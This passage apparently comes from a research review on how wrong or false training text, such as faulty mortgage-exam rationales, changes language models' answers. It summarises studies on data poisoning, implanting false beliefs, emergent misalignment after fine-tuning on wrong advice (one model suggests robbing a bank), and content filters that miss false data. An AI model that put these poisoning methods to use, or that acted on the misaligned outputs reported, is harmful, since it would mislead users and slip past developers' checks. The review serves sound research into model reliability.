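In most experiments so far, a large part of the relevant text was wrong. Regulatory exam preparation is probably a very small part of any pretraining corpus, so it also matters how little false text can change a model's answers. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied this by further training existing models on text that contained false statements. Their prompts afterwards contained no special phrase to activate the falsehood.

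One experiment used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts had claimed that police in New South Wales arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers put 100 passages based on the posts into a larger body of text, where they made up 1.76% of the tokens. They then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

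Models trained on the false passages asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson, and those ten produced 13 of the 15 false assertions. Across the three training runs on the false passages, the count ranged from 2 of 12 answers to 8 of 12.

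This shows that a share below 2% can be enough. It doesn't show that 2% of a full pretraining corpus would have the same effect, because the false passages came in a brief period of extra training and little of the surrounding text would have contradicted them. The experiment also doesn't identify the smallest amount that matters.

Only 7 of the 15 false answers gave the false figure 183, so a search for that number would have missed more than half of them. Others mentioned 133, 18 or 13 arrests. Tian and Rizoiu therefore varied the number and the legal description separately. Passages that referred to "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58% of answers, even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages that described charges led to no such claims, even when they gave the wrong number. Each percentage comes from only 12 answers, but the difference appeared in all three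 runs.

The same separation could occur with regulatory text. A model might retain the false idea that Saturday is not a business day without reproducing any flashcard, or it might state the correct number of days but define them wrongly. Testers who look only for copied answers would miss both errors.

### Would a standard benchmark notice?

For a broader test, Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9-billion-parameter model on false statements about either national capitals or the spleen. They compared its accuracy on the 14,042 questions of the MMLU benchmark with that of a copy given the same amount of training on true statements.

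| Subject of the false statements | Change from the original model | Change from the copy trained on true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | −4.39 points | −0.31 points |
| Spleen | −8.01 points | −0.21 points |

MMLU scores fell, but almost all of the drop came from the extra training itself. For capitals, the difference in score between training on false facts and training on true ones was small enough to be due to chance. A developer who saw only the overall score would have had no sign that the model had learned false facts. Tian and Rizoiu cite Peng and colleagues (2025), who also found that corrupted facts had little effect on broad benchmarks.

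In a Nature Medicine paper on data poisoning in medical language models, Alber and colleagues (2025) had clinical reviewers assess the harm in passages the models wrote, without telling the reviewers which model wrote each one. Tian and Rizoiu cite this as an example of evaluation that goes further than checking answers. Similar specialist review would suit regulatory text, where a fluent paragraph can contain a single wrong condition.

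### When the direct answer and the decision disagree

Asking a model about the affected fact is a better test than a general benchmark, but it can overstate or understate the effect. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 for each affected country. The models then favoured the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons.

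The researchers also built a game in which a program picked a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with a model trained on true statements. However, its overall accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because a mixture of answers based on the true and false capitals often led it to a third city. A false fact can therefore cause mistakes that do not resemble it.

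A model could also answer the direct question correctly and still make the wrong decision. With half as many false statements, two of the smaller models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smallest model's choice moved from the true capital to the false one. For the facts that still passed the direct test, the false capital had started with almost no chance, but the average margin was now equivalent to about 46% for it on the researchers' scale. A tester would have to record probabilities, not just right and wrong answers, to see this shift. Tian and Rizoiu did not measure calibration as such.

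In the bushfire experiment, the models gave the number 183 less often with further training, falling from 22 of 48 replies at an early stage to 3 of 48 at the end. But the errors that depended on this number persisted. In the researchers' checks of whether the reported number was above 50 or 100, wrong results rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. Some of these errors came from general drift, since models trained on neutral text were also wrong in 68 of 96 cases.

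Training on true statements did not always undo the effects of false ones. In one version of the capitals experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones. After corrective training, the models favoured the true capital in at least 96% of comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never learned the false capitals reached 88.4% after the same corrective training. These results come from one small model and three runs.

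Game accuracy was much higher, at 82.7%, when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones. Exam preparation is closer to this case, because the correct rules are usually available elsewhere in the training text. Even so, a developer who has tried to correct the Saturday mistake should ask the model whether Saturday counts and also have it calculate deadlines for loans signed on different days of the week, because it could give the right definition and still get the date wrong.

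## Experiments that fine-tune models on wrong advice

A practice question's rationale gives a whole answer and a reason for it in fluent prose, so it resembles advice more than it resembles the single statements and category labels used in the experiments so far. Several groups have fine-tuned language models on confidently worded wrong advice, including legal advice. Most were testing whether such advice makes a model behave badly in general. They measured accuracy only in passing, and none measured calibration on regulatory questions.

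### Legal answers with a known share of errors

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions and answers about law, health, finance or code. Between 10% and 90% of the answers in a set were correct. The wrong answers in each set were either all obvious or all subtle, except in code, where they were all obvious. One model trained mostly on subtle legal errors later claimed that US patents still go to the first person to invent, although the law now gives priority to the first to file. Because the old rule was once law, this error resembles one that an outdated flashcard would contain.

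Ouyang and colleagues describe the effect of small amounts of wrong data in two incompatible ways. In the abstract, they write that 10–25% wrong data "dramatically" degrades performance. In the results section, they call the effects of the same amounts "insignificant". The grades for 100 legal answers from each model mostly support the second description:

| Wrong answers in training | Poor or dangerous (obvious errors) | Poor or dangerous (subtle errors) | Excellent (obvious errors) | Excellent (subtle errors) |
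|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 85 | 0 | 1 |
| 75% | 41 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 8 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 78 | 78 |

When a quarter or less of the training answers were wrong, at most one legal answer in 100 was poor or dangerous, and no finance or health answers were. The code models gave 3 to 5 bad answers, about the same as the original GPT-4o, which gave 4.

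The number of excellent answers fell from 78 to fewer than ten, but the drop was almost as large with 10% wrong data as with 50%, so the wrong answers probably didn't cause most of it. Fine-tuning itself may have taught the model a plainer style that earned lower grades. Ouyang and colleagues can't rule this out because they never fine-tuned a model on entirely correct answers. The "100% correct" point in their graphs is GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

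The grades are fairly weak evidence. OpenAI's tools generated the test questions, and a language model graded the answers. Models trained on subtle errors mostly got better grades than models trained on the same share of obvious ones, either because subtle errors do less damage or because the grading model missed them. Two of the paper's three authors work for Invisible Technologies, a data company that could benefit from the paper's conclusion that developers need extremely careful data curation.

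A reliable grade would still not show whether small amounts of wrong data are harmless. At 10%, the model saw 600 wrong answers on many different legal points. Even if it had learned them all, 100 general questions would rarely have covered the same points. The table therefore shows whether the model learned to answer badly in general, but not whether it learned a particular false rule.

The same variety may explain why the models gave so few bad answers when most of the data was wrong. With 75% subtle errors in the data, only 10 legal answers in 100 were poor or dangerous, although a model that matched the frequencies in its data would give mostly wrong answers. The errors followed no common rule, and GPT-4o already had a good deal of legal knowledge. Fine-tuning on data that repeated one mistake would be a harder test.

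### Bad behaviour outside the subject

Emergent misalignment means that fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. In the experiment that named the effect, GPT-4o was fine-tuned to write insecure code and then suggested violence as a way to make money. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the bad behaviour must lie outside the subject of the training and must not be a side effect of lost ability. Giving wrong legal advice after training on wrong legal advice does not count, although that effect is more important for exam preparation.

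*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) examines which kinds of bad advice cause emergent misalignment. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one.

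In one legal example, a person in Virginia asks how the law protects the results of an ancestry DNA test. According to the correct answer, the federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act covers health insurance and employment but not life, disability or long-term-care insurance. The obviously wrong answer is that police have unrestricted access to every DNA database. One error in the subtly wrong answer is the claim that the federal act covers "every form of insurance, including life and long-term-care". This claim is a real rule without its exception, like the flashcard's claim that every refinancing borrower has a right of rescission.

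The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked each resulting model 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. Only the models trained on wrong advice gave misaligned answers, and this happened in all eight fields. One model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly.

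Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Part of this difference may come from the scoring. Models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, and the researchers replaced absurd answers with new samples instead of counting them as misaligned.

Wang and colleagues tested how much wrong data causes misalignment by mixing correct and wrong answers in sets of 6,000. A 25% share of subtly wrong health advice was enough to cause mild misalignment, while insecure code required a 75% share. A pattern of activity they had identified inside the model, which is strongest in text by or about morally dubious characters, rose noticeably with only 5% wrong data. They did not test mixtures for law, but Ouyang and colleagues did. Their legal models gave almost no harmful answers to general questions unless 90% of the training data was wrong. At that level, models trained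 on obvious errors gave harmful answers 30% of the time, and those trained on subtle errors did so 47% of the time.

All of this advice was deliberately wrong, whereas people who write bad practice questions usually believe they are correct. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on mathematics solutions in which people had made honest mistakes. After they excluded models that rambled, misalignment stayed below 1%, and the internal pattern was not very active. Honest mistakes may therefore not cause emergent misalignment. The researchers leave this possibility open, and they did not test human-written legal errors.

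A low misalignment score is weak evidence that a model's knowledge is sound. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned in both of their runs. In the runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task before it appeared. A model could similarly learn a set of wrong legal answers and show no sign of general bad behaviour.

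It is also easier to correct a model's general behaviour than the specific error it was taught. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on fewer than 150 correct answers. Retraining on either secure code or good health advice removed nearly all the misalignment. But after longer retraining, the model retrained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on health advice. By analogy, training on good answers about health would probably not teach a model that Saturday counts.

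### Three tests of what the model learned

Wrong health advice can hurt someone, so a model fine-tuned on it might change because the advice is harmful rather than because it is false. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from April 2026, on harmless wrong answers about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports.

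The sports questions are the closest to regulation. The researchers had a model write the wrong answers by applying the rule of a similar sport, mixing up two rulings that people often confuse, or slightly changing a number or time limit. Someone who applies Regulation CC's definition of a business day to rescission makes the same kind of mistake. The researchers also told the model not to hedge and to state the error "as confidently as if it were right". They removed these instructions before training, so each training example contained only a question and a confident wrong answer.

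They then had the model make each answer more wrong in three successive rewrites, and sorted the results into five levels. In one example, the mildest wrong answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid and the most extreme one had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst, though the models mostly kept their general ability.

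This seems to conflict with the OpenAI result that subtle errors are slightly worse than obvious ones. The experiments' different subjects could explain the conflict, since a subtly wrong answer about nosebleeds recommends a daily aspirin, which is still dangerous, while a subtly wrong answer in mathematics is only a slip.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also checked what the model had learned about the original subject, using questions that were not in the training data. They had three ways of doing this, and the results disagreed:

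- They asked the question openly. The model's answers were about as wrong as the ones it had trained on.
- They offered the true answer alongside one wrong answer from each level, and read off the probability of each letter. The model still preferred the true answer.
- They used a truthfulness probe, a simple classifier that learns to separate true from false statements using a model's internal activity. As the training data became more wrong, the probe became less able to tell the trained kind of wrong answer from the truth.

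The disagreement and the misalignment both grew as the data became more wrong. The researchers call the disagreement internal inconsistency and suggest that it causes the misalignment. Their evidence is a correlation, and very wrong answers also differ from mildly wrong ones in other ways, such as being absurd.

The gap between the open answers and the multiple-choice probabilities is the most useful finding for testing regulatory knowledge. A model trained on rationales that leave out Saturday might give Monday the highest probability when a tester offers four dates, yet still answer "Tuesday" when a borrower asks an open question. This gap and the difference Chhikara found between the two forms of question are reasons to include both forms in any test of bad exam material.

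The probe is harder to interpret. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) identifies several things that such probes can track instead of truth, including the probability the model assigns to a statement. Training on wrong answers raises the probability the model assigns to them, so the probe may have registered that increase instead of a change in what the model treats as true.

### A drift towards overconfidence

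Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also looked for changes in the models' general manner using persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as dishonesty or flattery. After training, each model answered 50 neutral questions, and the researchers measured how far its activity had shifted along eight of these directions. The shifts were largest for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and these three shifts were larger when the training answers were more wrong.

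This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that wrong answers make models overconfident. An assured tone can't be the whole explanation, because the same ban on hedging applied to both the mild and the extreme answers. But a persona vector measures how closely a model's manner resembles an overconfident one, without comparing its confidence with its accuracy. The model's position along the vector and its ECE are therefore separate measurements, and either could change without the other.

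A calibration test would also need a comparison model trained on correct answers. Without one, a researcher who fine-tuned a model on faulty exam questions and found it overconfident could not tell whether the errors were responsible, since ordinary later training already causes overconfidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares base models with their finished versions on 22,267 factual questions. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.017 to 0.264. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that training models to follow instructions improved their accuracy but worsened their calibration.

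### A false fact told as a story

In their last set of experiments, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues changed one fact at a time. They chose 12 facts that the model already knew and wrote three sets of training answers for each. The first set was true. For the second, they instructed a model to answer based on a false claim and never admit that it was false. For the third, they described a world in which the claim was true, including the consequences, and told the model that it knew this. They again removed the instructions before training, which left answers of similar length to the same kinds of question.

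One of the facts concerned Germany's Cannabis Act, which has allowed adults to possess limited amounts of cannabis since 1 April 2024. In the false version, parliament had rejected the bill and recreational use was still illegal. After training on the instructed version of this claim, the model's MMLU score was within about a point of the original.

Training on the story implanted the false facts more deeply than training on the instructed version. According to the probe, most models trained on the story ranked the false claim above the true one. Models trained on the instructed version also gave the false answer, but often still ranked the true fact higher internally. These instructed models were also more misaligned than the story-trained ones on at least 11 of the 12 facts. Among the instructed models, misalignment increased with how strongly the true fact had survived, with a correlation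 of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had already developed a fuller test of whether a model has absorbed a false fact. They define belief depth by whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents true statements. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, one at a time. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, from a detailed description of a world where the fact was true.

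Slocum and colleagues trained models on false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then tested whether the models would use these facts in tasks that never mentioned them, such as writing code for a smart oven, and the models generally did. The models also kept presenting most of the false facts as true after a direct warning that they had just been trained on something false, and after a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions.

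Longer reasoning did not help much either. In a separate test, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B wrote in one answer that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. It rarely reversed a position it had taken early in its reasoning.

Plausibility strongly affected how well false facts could be implanted. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It was much harder to make models reject the most plausible false facts, and even a probe designed to find implanted falsehoods could not separate them from true statements. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in how well the implanting worked on most measures.

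### Which kind of training a false rationale resembles

A fluent false rationale probably affects a model more like the story does than like the instruction does. No one has tested this, so it is an inference from the form of the text. The rationale that excludes weekends gives a reason, cites section 125 of the Truth in Lending Act and reaches a date that follows from its premise. Its claim is also plausible, since Saturday is not a business day under many other rules. A flashcard that gives only a wrong letter or date is closer to a bare assertion, and a model that knows the rule from elsewhere might repeat the card's answer without adopting the mistake behind it.

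If this is right, the rationale would do more damage than the answer key, and the damage would be harder to notice. The models that absorbed a false fact most fully were the least misaligned, so the models that were most wrong about that fact would score best on a test for bad behaviour. They might also be the most confident in the false fact, because less of the true answer would remain to compete with it. This last point is a guess, since neither group of researchers compared confidence with accuracy.

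The comparison is limited because a rationale is two or three sentences long, while the immersive answers worked through the consequences of a false fact across 120 questions. Slocum and colleagues found that training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on 40,000 varied documents when they asked the model about the fact directly, but much less well when the model had to apply the fact elsewhere. Hundreds of copies of one flashcard might therefore teach a model to say that Saturday doesn't count, while a varied set of practice questions built on the same mistake might teach it to calculate deadlines that way.

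### Concentrated training and scattered pages

All these experiments fine-tuned models on concentrated false material. Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents about one fact, or roughly one to five million tokens, to make a model adopt it. The online set of 628 mortgage flashcards would come to about 30,000 tokens at 50 tokens a card, and only a few cards concern rescission. In pretraining, those few would also compete with the regulation itself and everything written about it.

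Fewer false documents could be enough in other circumstances. Tian and Rizoiu changed what models wrote about the Australian bushfires with only 100 false passages, though they too used a short period of fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues were overwriting facts the model already knew, and a model would have less knowledge to overwrite about a rule that is rarely discussed outside exam preparation. They also found that, for plausible facts, repeated passes over a smaller set could replace many of the documents. Copying a flashcard to many sites repeats text in roughly the same way.

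Fine-tuning only on one kind of document also has side effects that pretraining may not have. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model only on documents about an implanted fact, it mentioned the fact in conversations that had little to do with it. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text reduced this. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not mix in ordinary text, so the drift towards overconfidence could partly be a similar side effect. The results therefore apply more to a company that fine-tunes a compliance assistant on a purchased question bank than to a developer whose web crawl picks up a few bad pages.

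### Whether screening catches the data

That company might hope to screen the question bank first. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested two content filters on their false facts: Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and GPT-4o, used as a judge of harm. They ran each filter on 400 answers from every set they screened.

| Training data | Flagged by Llama Guard | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
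| False facts (highest of any set) | 2.25% | 1.25% |
| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |

Most of the false sets had no flagged answers, because both filters screen for harm and the false statement that Germany rejected a cannabis bill is not harmful. Llama Guard also flagged almost half of the prudent financial advice, apparently because of its topic. It might therefore flag many answers to mortgage questions, whether or not they stated the law correctly.

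Persona vectors worked better. The researchers ran the training answers through the model before fine-tuning it and compared its internal activity on false answers and matching true ones. The false answers scored higher on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But the method did not reliably separate the instructed answers from the stories, even though the instructed answers caused more misalignment.

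A developer would struggle to use this comparison on exam material because it depends on having a true version of every answer, and anyone who had that would already know which answers were false. Without the true versions, the developer would have only the scores, which vary by subject. In a related test on a smaller model, wrong sports answers scored lower on dishonesty than the average for all the subjects, even though their scores rose as the answers became more wrong. No single cut-off could therefore pick out the false sets.

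The researchers also used the vectors to assess the data through a model that already knew the truth. A model may not know an obscure regulatory rule, and the vectors might then fail to distinguish a false rationale from a true one. Checking each rationale against the law in force would be more reliable, but the researchers did not test a filter that does this. They also left out methods that trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, because there is no behaviour to trace before fine-tuning.

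## How source and tone affect what a model learns

A web crawl that collects a wrong rationale about rescission may also collect Regulation Z, the CFPB's consumer page and a loan officer's forum post. In the simplest form of frequency matching, each page adds one count for or against treating Saturday as a business day. A real model might instead learn to give less weight to kinds of text that often disagree with other sources, which would protect it from bad exam material. It might also give more weight to polished, textbook-like prose, which would make the same material more harmful.

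### Random tags as sources

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn from experience that one source is better than another. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and gave most of the people random aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Definitions in the training text linked aliases to people. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings and meant nothing at the start. The experiment had three steps:

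1. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers. If one linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, another text asked what xyz did and answered "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never fitted.
2. They continued training on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. This stage contained no questions, so treating the tags differently could not reduce the training loss.
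3. They asked the model questions about the new aliases.

The model did better on aliases whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. It had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference came from how much it used them afterwards. The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 runs.

The gap widened when the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for. However, definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen before the second step, led to more correct answers than definitions with the reliable tag. If a good record increased a source's influence, the result for the new tag should have fallen between those for the other two. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no explanation for this result, which disappeared when they trained on all the data at once. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a bad record lowers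 a source's influence than that a good record raises it.

In another version, definitions with the reliable tag matched the training answers for 95% of people, and definitions with the unreliable tag matched them for 5%. The model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the training answers contradicted the wrong ones. When half the definitions with each tag were correct, the tag made no difference.

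The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with size, so it could be stronger in current models. But all the experiments used toy data, and the researchers call testing on realistic training text an important next step.

A distinctive marker does not lower a text's influence by itself. Slocum and colleagues put the same short marker at the start of every document about a false fact, and the models still applied the fact in ordinary tasks. Unlike the unreliable tag, that marker was not associated with errors, because nothing else in the training text confirmed or contradicted the documents that carried it.

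### Formal writing

Web pages have no reliability tags, but their style might serve the same purpose. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting versions of five facts: birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. One version appeared in five texts in one style, such as newspaper prose, and the other in five texts in a second style, such as social media posts. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, an open model from 2023, on these texts, then checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability in a plain sentence. A score of 50% means no preference.

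| Styles compared | Comparisons won by the first style |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Good and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

The preference for newspapers over social media was 77.6% for birth dates but only 52.5% for employers. It also varied from 57.2% to 77.3% across the four models compared, and it grew with model size within the Pythia family. A match in style between the training text and the test sentences cannot explain the preference, because models still favored newspapers over novels when the test sentences imitated a novel.

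Li and colleagues think that a style gains influence by agreeing with the rest of the data. To test this, they attributed conflicting facts about people to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, they added texts in a neutral style and varied how often these supported each group's version. For the rest, each version appeared once, with no other text supporting it. When the neutral texts supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference between the versions for the remaining people. As the support became more uneven, the model increasingly favoured the better-supported group, even on people the neutral texts never mentioned. The same happened when the two groups differed only in whether their volume numbers were above or below 1,000.

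The preference for newspaper style over novels disappeared when neutral texts supported both styles equally, and it reversed when nine out of ten supported the novels. Agreement with other text can therefore create or remove a preference during fine-tuning. The original preference may have arisen the same way in pretraining, but this remains a guess because varying the pretraining data would have cost too much.

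### Two predictions for exam preparation

A printed rationale has many of the features that won these comparisons. It uses full sentences and correct spelling, and may cite a statute, as EstatePass's wrong rationale does. It would probably have an advantage over a hasty, misspelled forum post that correctly counts Saturday, but it should have little over Regulation Z or the CFPB's explanations, which are at least as formal.

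Disagreement with the statutes should have the opposite effect. If practice questions often contradicted the regulation and the official commentary, a model could learn to absorb less from text in that format. But most practice questions are probably right, judging by how rare wrong answer keys were in MMLU and at Siriraj. Even if 10% of online practice questions were wrong, the experiment with imperfect tags suggests that a model would absorb those more readily because the other 90% were right.

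Web sources also differ much less in reliability than the sources in that experiment, where text with one tag was wrong at least 95% of the time. No common type of web page about mortgage law is likely to be wrong that often, so a model has a weaker signal for learning which sources are reliable.

A narrower clue could be more useful. The result with volume numbers suggests that a model could learn to discount study guides published before a certain year. But an undated flashcard has no date to learn from, and a publisher's name doesn't help with EstatePass, whose site has both rules. The clue's position matters too, since Li and colleagues found that their model grouped newspapers by reliability when the name opened the text, but not when it came at the end. A date or publisher's name in a page's footer might come too late to help.

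A model can learn to discount wrong exam-preparation material only if other text contradicts it, so discounting would offer little protection against errors about an obscure rule that appears almost only in such material.

### Web addresses, quality scores and junk

Developers can make the source explicit by putting a page's web address before its text. Experiments in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) on how much knowledge a model can store support this idea. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people. In one test, only an eighth of the text was useful, and it mentioned each person 100 times. The rest was junk about 100 million other people, each mentioned too rarely for the model to learn anything about them.

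The junk cut the useful knowledge a model could store by a factor of 20, compared with training on the useful text alone. When every useful text began with one special symbol, the loss fell to a factor of two. Nothing in the training explained the symbol, so the model had to learn from the text that it marked facts worth storing. In a different test, junk that repeated facts about only 1,000 people did no harm.

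The junk did not contradict the useful text, so the results show how junk crowds out useful text rather than how a model chooses between conflicting claims. They suggest that many copies of one flashcard would not stop a model from learning unrelated rules, but that a large amount of varied, low-value text might, especially if a rule appears as rarely as the Massachusetts four-year limit.

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real web pages, and put a label before 90% of the documents giving the page's full web address, topic or quality. The model trained with addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match the average score of the ordinary model, trained without labels, on nine benchmarks. Topic and quality labels made no noticeable difference. The addresses helped only when the test prompt included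 five worked examples. When the prompt had no examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 46.9% and the ordinary model averaged 46.7%.

Six months later, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) revised the finding about quality. The earlier labels had only three levels, because the scores were rounded and the data set already excluded low-scoring pages. With scores at least ten times finer, the model again needed only 60 billion tokens. A site's name and the rest of the address each contributed too. The researchers also put the same five meaningless tokens before every document. The model came to process these tokens differently for high-quality and low-quality text, so it had picked up some signal of quality without any label.

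Those scores rate educational value rather than accuracy. A language model graded a sample of pages, and a simpler program learned to predict its grades. A clear, well-organised page that leaves out Saturday could score as highly as a correct one. Neither study tested which of two conflicting facts a model adopts. The final gain from addresses was only about one percentage point on general benchmarks.

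At least one recent model was trained with such labels on a large scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose pretraining texts were labeled by content type, language, domain and source. Its developers did this to make training more efficient, but in principle the labels could also help a model learn that certain flashcard sites contradict regulators.

### True statements in company

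The statements around a claim may also indicate its reliability. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn to separate true from false because true statements tend to appear near each other. If the first claim on a page is false, a model can predict the rest better by expecting more falsehoods.

The demonstration used a very small model trained on pairs of facts. In each example, either both facts were correct or both had random answers. The model first memorised the correct answers, then more slowly developed an internal signal that distinguished true first facts from false ones. After that, it predicted the second fact confidently when the first was true and less confidently when it was false.

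The value of such a signal depends on the mix of true and false examples. If ρ is the share of true ones and there are very many possible answers, knowing which kind of example it is saves this many bits when predicting the second answer:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

Tracking truth saves a model a full bit when half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. A model therefore has much less to gain from doing so when its corpus is mostly accurate.

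On this account, a model would recognize a page full of errors as unreliable but would miss one miskeyed question in a good question bank. A more basic problem is that, in the small model, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often with a given subject. If most pages on rescission left out Saturday, the same mechanism would represent the mistake as true. A truthfulness probe like the one Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used might then classify the wrong rule as true.

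The evidence from real text is more limited. In a collection of news articles, about 2.1% of events were labeled "certain-false", and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, not whether the article is accurate. The false answers in the small model were also random, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about a consistent false rule.

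### What sounds true

A false rule may also have an advantage just because it sounds right. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed two open model families, OLMo3 and Apertus, through pretraining. In one test, they gave the model correctly labelled statements that were obviously true or obviously false, then asked it to label common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that had learned only what sounds true would do badly.

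During training, the models switched back and forth on this test between answers that were true and answers that only sounded true, while their results on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. On a related test, in which the answers to simple sums formed a misleading sequence, OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Averaging five successive versions of the model reduced the swings on that kind of test but did not remove them. Larger models were steadier, but they showed the same behaviour on harder tasks.

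The false claim that Saturday is not a business day under the rescission rule sounds truer than the actual rule, because many offices close on Saturdays. Whether a model gets the rule right might therefore depend partly on when its developers stopped pretraining. Anyone who trains two copies of a model to measure the effect of wrong practice questions should compare them at several points in pretraining, since a difference at one point could be a temporary swing. Wen and colleagues mostly tested models that had not been trained further after pretraining, so the swings may look different in finished chatbots.

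### Sources named in a prompt

Much of the recent work on sources studies those in prompts rather than training data, which matters for systems that search for documents before answering. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, with each fact attributed to an invented source. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But repeating the less credible source's version could reverse the preference. A compliance assistant that retrieved one CFPB page and several copies of a wrong flashcard might therefore give the flashcard's answer.

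In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models also moved towards a suggested answer even when the prompt described its source as right 0% of the time. Advice from a source that is always wrong is evidence against the suggested answer, so the models should have moved away from it.

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that models differ widely in how much a source's stated reliability affects them. For Google's Gemma, the paper's measure of susceptibility to wrong hints rose from 1.3% when the prompt called the source 20% reliable to 58.6% when it said 90%. Qwen3-32B followed hints at similar rates at both reliability levels.

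A model that rated sources accurately could still make mistakes, because a source's credibility can depend on the claim. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) discusses this as a central weakness of giving each source one overall rating. For example, an exam-preparation site could be excellent on disclosure forms but wrong about rescission.

These preferences do not show how a model weighs sources during training, because a prompt names the source and puts the two versions side by side. In training data, the versions appear in separate documents that may not name a source.

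### Where stated confidence comes from

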